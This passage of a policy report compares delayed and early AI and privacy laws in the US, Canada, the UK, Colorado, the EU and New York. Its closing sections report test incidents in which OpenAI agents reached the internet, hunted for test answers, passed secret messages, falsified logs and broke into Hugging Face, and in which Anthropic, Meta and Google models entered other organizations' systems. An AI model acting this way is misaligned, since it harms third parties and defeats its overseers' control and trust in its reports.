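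In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, published a new draft called the American Privacy Rights Act. It had stronger enforcement but would still have displaced many state laws. In June the sponsors removed provisions on discrimination and the assessment of algorithms to try to win Republican votes. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still opposed the bill. The committee canceled its vote on 27 June, shortly before the meeting was due to start.

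McMorris Rodgers left Congress in January 2025, and House Republicans formed a new working group to start again. No comprehensive successor bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. About 20 states have passed their own privacy laws, which gives companies more reason to want a single federal law but also means more state politicians have a law to defend.

Scandals have given Congress reason to legislate on data privacy. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax disclosed a breach that exposed the data of more than 140 million people, and in 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Neither scandal resolved the disputes over state law and whether individuals should be able to sue.

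### Canada's AI bill

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as one part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act originally covered "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than frontier AI specifically. Developers would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, with large fines for serious violations.

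The bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later by regulation. Critics disliked this and complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill. They also objected that the official enforcing it would belong to the department that promoted the AI industry. Some wanted Parliament to separate the AI part from the privacy part, and others wanted the government to withdraw it and start again.

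ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced. In late 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose models, which would have brought the bill closer to the frontier AI bills discussed here. But the House of Commons committee was still working through the privacy provisions when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. Parliament was suspended the same day, which killed every unfinished government bill.

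The critics got rid of a poor bill, but no law with comparable duties appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the country would put less emphasis on regulation and more on adoption. Canada has instead relied on a voluntary code for generative AI from 2023 and an AI safety institute that it launched in 2024, neither of which can compel a developer to do anything.

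It's hard to say how much of this was due to the bill's faults. A narrower AI bill might have passed before the resignation. But the government had expected to spend about two years writing regulations, so even a bill passed in 2023 might not have been in force when the government changed.

### The UK's frontier AI bill

The UK case is unusual because ministers promised a bill but never introduced it. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour then won a large majority in the House of Commons, so it faced no obstacle like the US Senate's 60-vote rule. In the July 2024 King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, the government said only that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation".

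The original plan for the UK's AI safety bill was modest. Nine companies had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, and the bill would have made that agreement legally binding, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year.

Ministers then gave a series of reasons for not doing so. An early one was probably the fear of losing investment from large, mobile, mostly American companies, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to test AI "long before we regulate".

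Ministers then put the bill off until the summer of 2025 because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported. When summer came, Kyle said he wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session, covering copyright as well as safety. That meant waiting at least another year, according to TechMarketView's *UK government delays AI regulation* (2025).

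The plan most closely resembled the case for waiting at this point, since ministers gave up a short bill for a larger one. But the larger bill also covered copyright, one of the most bitter disputes in British technology policy, which set musicians and publishers against AI companies. By combining the two subjects, Kyle made the testing requirement depend on settling an argument that had little to do with it.

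Kyle moved to another post in September 2025. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, had no AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The government had decided to deal with AI through reforms to particular sectors, according to DLA Piper's *The King’s Speech 2026* (2026). Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that by late July Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer and the new government had disbanded the technology department.

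The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the necessary data centers and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on licensed material, and one that copies without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. A ban on training in Britain also wouldn't stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London.

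The latest and most serious reason came on 6 December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a legal duty could lose Britain its access to frontier models, and that no single country could pass such a law. Officials also feared that a new regulator might lose the country's AI Security Institute its early access to American models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Losing that access would make it harder for the government to find dangerous capabilities before release.

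Reynolds is right that the UK has limited leverage. Ritchie and colleagues accept that companies might leave a market of its size if it imposed requirements they didn't already meet, so they propose basing the law on commitments the companies have already made. California and New York have also shown that a single jurisdiction can pass a frontier AI law, though California has an advantage because many of the developers are based there.

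The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith blames regulation, but a frontier AI law can't explain the UK figure, because the UK doesn't have one. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU also includes the effects of every other difference between the two markets. A light testing duty would probably not cause a large loss of access, although losing one important model might be enough to prove Reynolds right.

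Voluntary access isn't secure either. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the labs and US officials to keep the institute's pre-release access to models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

Part of the original plan may become law by another route. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy and health. Smith says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies, require tests and impose sanctions, and that it could cover, for example, a developer whose model an energy company relied on. Smith objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time to examine such broad powers. The details would have to wait for consultation and secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves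 to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, any general duty to report incidents, and any power to stop a release. The 2024 bill was supposed to provide roughly the power to access models.

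### Were the later laws better drafted?

Each delay in the table starts with the introduction of the first bill or, for the UK, with the King's Speech of July 2024. Where there is no successor, the delay runs to early December 2026.

| Case | Delay | Trigger for passage | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug safety | 5 years | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide | Added safety review before sale; dropped most FDA control of advertising |
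| US health reform | 16 years | Election of a large Democratic majority | Dropped compulsory alliances and universal coverage; kept most employer insurance |
| US climate law | 13 years | A budget procedure and one senator's agreement | Replaced a national cap on emissions with subsidies |
| US privacy law | 4½ years so far | None | The 2024 draft strengthened enforcement, then lost its discrimination provisions |
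| Canada's AI bill | 4½ years so far | None | A voluntary code and a safety institute, with no binding duties |
| UK frontier AI bill | 2 years 5 months so far | None for the full bill | Narrower powers proposed through a cybersecurity bill |

Only the drug law was clearly better than the bill it replaced, and even that judgment depends on how much weight one gives to advertising. The health and climate laws differed from the earlier bills mainly in ways that made them easier to pass. Clinton's bill would have covered more people, and the 2009 climate bill would have put a legal limit on emissions, which subsidies do not do. Someone who disliked compulsory health alliances or high energy prices could reasonably prefer the later laws, but that preference is about policy, and the extra time for drafting had little to do with those differences.

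The Affordable Care Act shows how little the extra time can help. One clause offered subsidies to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State", though the federal government ran the exchanges in most states. A literal reading would have taken subsidies away from millions of people. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2015, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Act had "more than a few examples of inartful drafting".

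Congress had been debating health reform for decades when Democrats lost their 60th Senate seat in January 2010, before the two chambers had agreed on a final text. The House therefore had to accept the Senate's version and make what changes it could in a separate budget bill. A long delay does not guarantee careful drafting if the final negotiations are rushed.

Delay also gave lawmakers time to add other subjects to their bills. Canada combined AI with privacy in one bill, and the UK planned to combine it with copyright. The successful health and climate laws were also large packages, but their supporters had a majority ready to vote for the whole package. Without a majority, each added subject brings new opponents, who then have a reason to block the rest of the bill.

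Waiting worked particularly badly for people who wanted stronger rules. The unions in 1974, Cantwell in 2022 and some of the Canadian critics had reasonable objections to the proposals, but none got a stronger law within the next four years. They may still have been right to object, since a bad federal privacy law could have displaced better state ones, but they seem to have expected another chance sooner than was realistic.

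Whether a bill kept its sponsor may also have mattered. Copeland promoted his drug bill for five years and died days before Roosevelt signed it. McMorris Rodgers, Trudeau and Kyle all left the posts from which they could have pushed their bills, which fits Gelman's finding that ideas disappear more often when their sponsors leave.

### Was a disaster needed?

A disaster was decisive in only one of the three successes. Health reform passed after an election, and climate legislation passed after a change of method and a deal with Senator Joe Manchin. California also enacted SB 53 without waiting for a catastrophe.

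Congress has passed safety and environmental laws after disasters often enough that the pattern should be taken seriously. In 1962 a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver on drug prices and testing was in trouble until Americans learned that thalidomide had harmed children abroad. Congress then passed the testing provisions but left out his main proposals on prices. In 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress required American plants to report the toxic chemicals they released. Congress had debated oil spill liability since the 1970s but passed a comprehensive law only in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

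The Bhopal law is the closest of these to the disclosure duties in frontier AI bills. The disaster mainly added political pressure, since companies already knew roughly what they were releasing and legislators didn't need a new scientific discovery to make them publish it.

Other disasters produced no law, or made one harder to pass. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. When the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill began in April 2010, senators negotiating over climate legislation had been offering more offshore drilling in return for votes. After the spill, that concession was much harder to make.

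Smaller incidents can have some effect. In the weeks before the UK proposed its cybersecurity amendment, Breese reported that AI agents from American labs had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The timing suggests that these incidents helped prompt the amendment, though ministers proposed powers centered on cybersecurity rather than the general bill they had promised.

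When a disaster leads to a law, the law tends to focus on what went wrong. The 1938 Act required evidence that a new drug was safe, because Elixir Sulfanilamide had been poisonous, but Congress didn't require evidence that drugs worked until after another scandal. An AI law written after a cyberattack could easily neglect biological weapons.

Preparation also affects the result. In 1938 Congress could act within months partly because Copeland's bill had already passed the Senate, and legislators could add the new safety rule to it. The UK has a committee's list of gaps and an amendment about cybersecurity. If a serious accident persuaded ministers to pass the bill they promised in 2024, they would still have to introduce it and settle the postponed arguments about scope, enforcement and access.

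## Can a legislature pass a law now and correct it later?

The main alternative to waiting is to pass a bill with known faults and fix them later. If an accident happens, the legislature can then amend that law instead of having to write one from scratch.

Colorado, the European Union and New York all passed AI laws early, and each reopened its law within about two years. These early rules were evidently not hard to undo. It is less clear whether legislators repaired the laws or weakened them. Colorado's law and much of the EU's cover uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models, but they are still evidence of how legislators treat an AI law after passing it.

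### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment by software). The businesses using them also had to run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact every year, tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them, and let them appeal.

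In a letter to legislators, Polis worried about burdening a young industry and about states adopting conflicting rules. He also pointed out that the act covered discriminatory results even if nobody had intended them. He asked legislators to improve the act before its main duties began on 1 February 2026.

That gave them 20 months, but they couldn't agree on a rewrite. A bill to amend the act failed in May 2025. In August, at a special session called mainly for the state budget, legislators settled for moving the start date to 30 June 2026. The main duties of the 2024 act never applied to anyone. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the new date, the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

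The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology". It relies mostly on telling people when such technology was used in an important decision about them and letting them challenge a bad outcome. It drops the general duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world effects. The legislature improved parts of the law but weakened it overall. The new law is probably clearer, since a lender can understand a duty to explain a refusal more easily than a duty to take "reasonable care". But an impact assessment makes the business look for discrimination before it harms anyone, while a notice leaves the rejected applicant to suspect it and complain. One applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else, so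 some discrimination that an assessment would have found will go unnoticed.

Businesses have pressed for changes from the start. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and enforcement was still on hold in October, according to Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Technology, banking and other business groups have also asked the state's attorney general to revisit his draft rules under the new law, objecting to possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time for implementation, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. In early December 2026, Colorado had a replacement law due to start within a month, but it was uncertain how soon the state would enforce it.

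### Why did the EU postpone its high-risk rules?

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The most demanding ones apply to high-risk systems, which are either AI for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, or AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must, among other things, manage their risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products.

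Lawmakers wrote these duties in broad terms and left the details to technical standards. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has officially recognized, the law presumes it has met the corresponding duty. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the duties require, such as what counts as an appropriate level of accuracy.

The standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

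The schedule was part of the problem. The request came 14 months before the final law, so the committees began work on a text that legislators were still changing. They then had only about nine months between the final version and the first deadline. Standards bodies also work by consensus, which is slow even for familiar products, and engineers had no established method for testing whether a hiring tool threatens someone's fundamental rights.

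Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, the European Parliament and Council blamed both delays for a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay itself. Negotiators then missed their target of late April 2026 because they disagreed about products, according to Mondaq (2026). The EU published the omnibus on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties for listed uses had been due to start six days after that.

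### What did the omnibus change?

The omnibus did more than move dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original rule | After the omnibus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Duties start 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk products | Duties start 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Machinery | Act applies directly | Machinery law must adopt similar requirements by 2 August 2028 | Moved |
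| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | 4 months later for those systems |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development | Weaker |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Stricter |
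| The Commission's AI Office | Supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model | Also supervises AI in very large online platforms, with detailed powers to inspect and fine | Stricter |
| Main duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 | No change | None |

The amendments weakened the duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025. An independent online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is otherwise right that they rolled back nothing already in force.

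The delay also has a lasting effect, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the original date, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have been covered from its first sale, but now it is exempt until such a change. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Companies revise software often, so many tools will lose the exemption, but the omnibus gave companies 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market.

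The EU mostly postponed its high-risk rules rather than rewriting them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU missed a chance to fix this in the omnibus. Supporters of the rules could be equally unhappy with the omnibus, since they have to wait longer for the same protection.

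The Act's rules for general-purpose models are its closest equivalent to a frontier AI bill. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

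These rules probably escaped the delay because they didn't depend on standards. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked for any, European Parliament Research notes. It relied instead on a voluntary code of practice. The code came out in July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the duties began, so developers had some guidance. Following it doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. It is too early to tell how well the rules work, because the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months.

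### New York signed first and amended afterwards

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, less than two weeks before the bill would have died, on condition that legislators change it. Governors negotiate such changes, called "chapter amendments", with a bill's sponsor and legislative leaders, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul has actively used them as an alternative to the veto, according to the New York Law Journal (2025).

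DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's signing memorandum, in which she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and that legislators resisted and won back some of what they had lost. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

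| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on training computation | Frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including when a company believes a threat is imminent | Within 72 hours of an incident, or of reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred |
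| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Start date | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Some of these changes made the law more specific or easier to administer. The new office can write detailed rules, which no California agency can do under SB 53. Large developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", a phrase that legislators added to California's wording. Those developers must also register with the office and help pay for it. The two states' laws are now so similar that a developer can use most of the same paperwork for both.

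But Hochul's objection doesn't explain the most important changes. A $1 million fine is no more specific than a $10 million one. The ban on releasing dangerous models was vague, but legislators could have defined "unreasonable risk" more precisely instead of deleting the ban. The revenue test isn't clearer than the spending test either, and it excludes some companies that the spending test would have covered. Route Fifty's examples are start-ups that rely on venture capital and Chinese developers with relatively low revenue.

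Technology companies had lobbied hard for a weaker law. State Senator Andrew Gounardes accused the industry of trying to write its own safety rules, but he still called the result the strongest law in the country. His co-sponsor, Alex Bores, said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Both had a point, because Hochul could have let the bill die.

New York took about nine months to get from the legislature's vote to a settled text. California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047, took 13 months to get from that bill's passage to the signing of SB 53. The two laws impose similar duties, although New York's requires faster incident reporting and sets higher fines for repeat violations. Hochul's method therefore looks somewhat better than a veto, but she could copy a law that another state had already negotiated, and Newsom couldn't.

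Counsel Stack's *§ 1424 — Scope* (2026) reproduces a section of the unamended act marked as effective on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments. New York's stronger, unamended law may therefore have been formally in force for about a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it.

The state is now preparing for 1 January. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and the new office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets for a federal challenge under President Trump's executive order against state AI rules.

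### What did early passage cost?

No public estimate covers all three laws, but the EU's costs were probably the largest. The Commission put the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The omnibus postpones most of this spending rather than wasting it, because the duties will still take effect.

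The last-minute timing was worse, because a careful company would have already spent the money in time for August 2026, while a competitor that had gambled on a delay could wait another 16 months. Both companies could reasonably gamble next time. If a legislature often postpones its deadlines, fewer businesses will prepare for them.

Colorado's businesses have had to plan for three start dates. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on his draft rules for 26 October 2026, 67 days before the law takes effect. Legislators have also spent parts of three years arguing over the same act.

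New York's approach was cheaper for companies because Hochul and the legislators had agreed on the main changes before she signed the bill. Few companies would have spent much on complying with a version they knew would change.

These costs came mostly from duties that needed technical standards or detailed rules. They are a fair argument against imposing such duties before the state is ready, but a weaker one against early laws in general.

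### Clauses that make correction routine

Legislators can plan for mistakes when they write a law, and they have several kinds of clause to choose from. Each has a weakness.

A sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless legislators renew it, is the most forceful way to make them revisit a law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats, had a sunset date of 30 September 2025. Both parties broadly supported renewing it, but the date coincided with a government shutdown over the budget, and the protection lapsed until Congress revived it in November. A sunset clause on incident reporting could lapse in the same way, leaving companies free to stop reporting, and opponents of the law would only have to delay its renewal past the expiry date.

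The European Commission's power to change parts of the EU AI Act renews by default. Article 97 grants the power for five years from August 2024, then extends it for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. This prevents an accidental lapse, but it also makes it easy to renew the power without thinking about it. The Commission must, however, report on the power nine months before each period ends.

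Mandatory reviews are less risky. From 1 January 2028, New York's Department of Financial Services must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes to the law it recommends. The legislature can ignore the report, as legislatures often do. A yearly report may also be too slow for AI, since the first will arrive a year after the law takes effect.

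The EU also has to keep its list of banned practices under review, and in this case legislators did act. They added the two new bans because AI tools for making fake nude images had spread widely. Public anger probably mattered more than the review clause, but the existing list was an obvious place to put the bans.

Agencies can respond faster if they can change a threshold themselves. Article 51 of the EU Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models as technology improves. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But officials can raise a threshold as easily as lower it, and companies can lobby them with much less publicity than a vote would attract.

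New York's law has another kind of updating clause, for changes in federal law. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, the new office can let developers follow those instead. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates New York law. The clause avoids duplicate reporting without another vote by the legislature, but it applies only to incident reports and doesn't stop Congress from overriding the rest of the law.

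Legislators can also phase duties in by date, as Article 113 of the EU Act does. Bans started in February 2025, duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and high-risk duties were to follow. This gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but it gives opponents the same time to campaign. Almost everything that the omnibus delayed was a duty that hadn't started yet. Colorado's long wait before its start date had the same result. By contrast, SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, and nobody had much time to postpone it. (This comparison isn't entirely fair, because heavy duties need longer preparation and attract more opposition, so they might have been delayed anyway.)

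The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it brings back the original problem if the standards are late again. With one standard published by October 2026 and the first duties due in December 2027, another delay is quite possible.

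### Did the laws get better or worse?

The table treats the main parts of the EU Act separately because the omnibus affected them so differently.

| Law | First start date | Start date as of December 2026 | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 11 months | Diluted, with some repairs |
| EU high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | Mostly postponed |
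| EU high-risk products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | Mostly postponed |
| EU general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force | None | Left alone |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | About 9 months | Diluted, with better oversight |

Legislators weakened two of the three laws. They delayed and slightly weakened parts of the third, the EU Act, made other parts stricter, and left its rules for frontier models almost unchanged. Each law gained something useful, but none clearly improved overall. This small set overstates how often early laws change, because it includes only laws that legislators reopened and leaves out laws like SB 53, which took effect on time.

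These cases also provide little evidence about whether legislators learn from experience. Most of the corrections came before the duties had started, so legislators were responding to predictions and lobbying rather than to results. The EU's changes to staff training are an exception. The cases therefore offer little support for the argument, often made by people who favor passing a law early, that a government will see how it works and then adjust it. They also give little reason to expect that a weak law will be strengthened later.

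Passing a law early didn't bring its duties into force much sooner either. The delays in Colorado and New York were about as long as the year California lost to Newsom's veto, and the EU's were as long or longer. But these governments did change the default. Colorado's duties will start on 1 January unless someone stops them, so businesses that want more time have to keep asking for it, whereas supporters of SB 1047 had to begin again after Newsom vetoed it.

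## What was released, and what went wrong, while bills waited?

The harm from delaying a frontier AI bill depends on what the bill would have changed in the meantime. Between September 2024 and December 2026, developers released many frontier models, and some models broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests. The bills would have allowed most of the releases, so the harm depends mainly on whether an earlier law would have prevented the break-ins or revealed them sooner.

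### Which models came out before the laws took effect?

The table groups some of the best-known releases according to which frontier AI laws were in force at the time. SB 1047's main duties would have started on 1 January 2025.

| Period | Frontier AI law in force | Major releases |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to 1 August 2025 | None | OpenAI's o1-preview (12 September 2024), DeepSeek's R1 (20 January 2025), xAI's Grok 3 (17 February), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (27 February), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Meta's Llama 4 (5 April), OpenAI's o3 (16 April), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (22 May), xAI's Grok 4 (9 July) |
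| 2 August to 31 December 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose models | GPT-5 (7 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| Since 1 January 2026 | EU rules and California's SB 53 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), Claude Mythos Preview (April, selected users only), Claude Fable 5 (9 June); Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (all in use by early December) |

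Fourteen of these models came out in 2025, when SB 1047 would have been in force but California had no frontier AI law. Nine of the 14 also came out before the EU's rules took effect, and the EU gave developers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

SB 1047 would probably have covered far fewer than 14 releases, because it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, and there appears to be no current public count of models above that threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were several times over it. Most of Anthropic's models were not over it, if the company's recent figures are right.

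It has also been hard to tell whom SB 53 covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three states' laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that complied with all three could therefore still have released every model in the table.

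### Did companies publish the documents they had promised?

Voluntary commitments partly made up for the missing laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had one by then. xAI had only a draft, which covered future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six.

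Companies were less reliable about documenting individual models. Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with a new model to describe the safety tests they ran. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. xAI published its card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never published a system card for it because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

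SB 53 was a response to this sort of unevenness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists, among other duties, a transparency report that a developer must publish no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. If the law had been in force in July 2025, California could have sought a fine of up to $1 million from xAI over Grok 4. Google might still have disputed what counts as a release, and OpenAI might have disputed what counts as a frontier model.

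These lapses left the public without information about some models for a few weeks, and nobody has linked them to any harm. That is a small loss from a year's delay. But system cards mostly describe models that companies release, and the worst known incident of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 it detected an intrusion into its systems, which turned out to come from a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

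OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had given its agents a cybersecurity test, and they went looking for the answers. They reached the internet, which the test was supposed to prevent, and left each other secret messages. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

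KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it announced the breach on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the agents' behavior. In a technical report published on 26 August, the company traced the behavior back to May, more than two months before the breach, and called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The New York Times later reported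 that staff had raised concerns months before the hack and that executives had pushed for faster testing, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Other companies' models did the same

Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the test connected to the real internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what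 they had done, unlike in OpenAI's case.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies. Reuters then linked OpenAI to an attack the company had not disclosed, in which its agents took over a German website in May.

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, but they weaken one of the objections to SB 1047. In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Mass casualties are still hypothetical, but a model has now acted outside its developer's control and attacked strangers.

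### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking, and they could use it to secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

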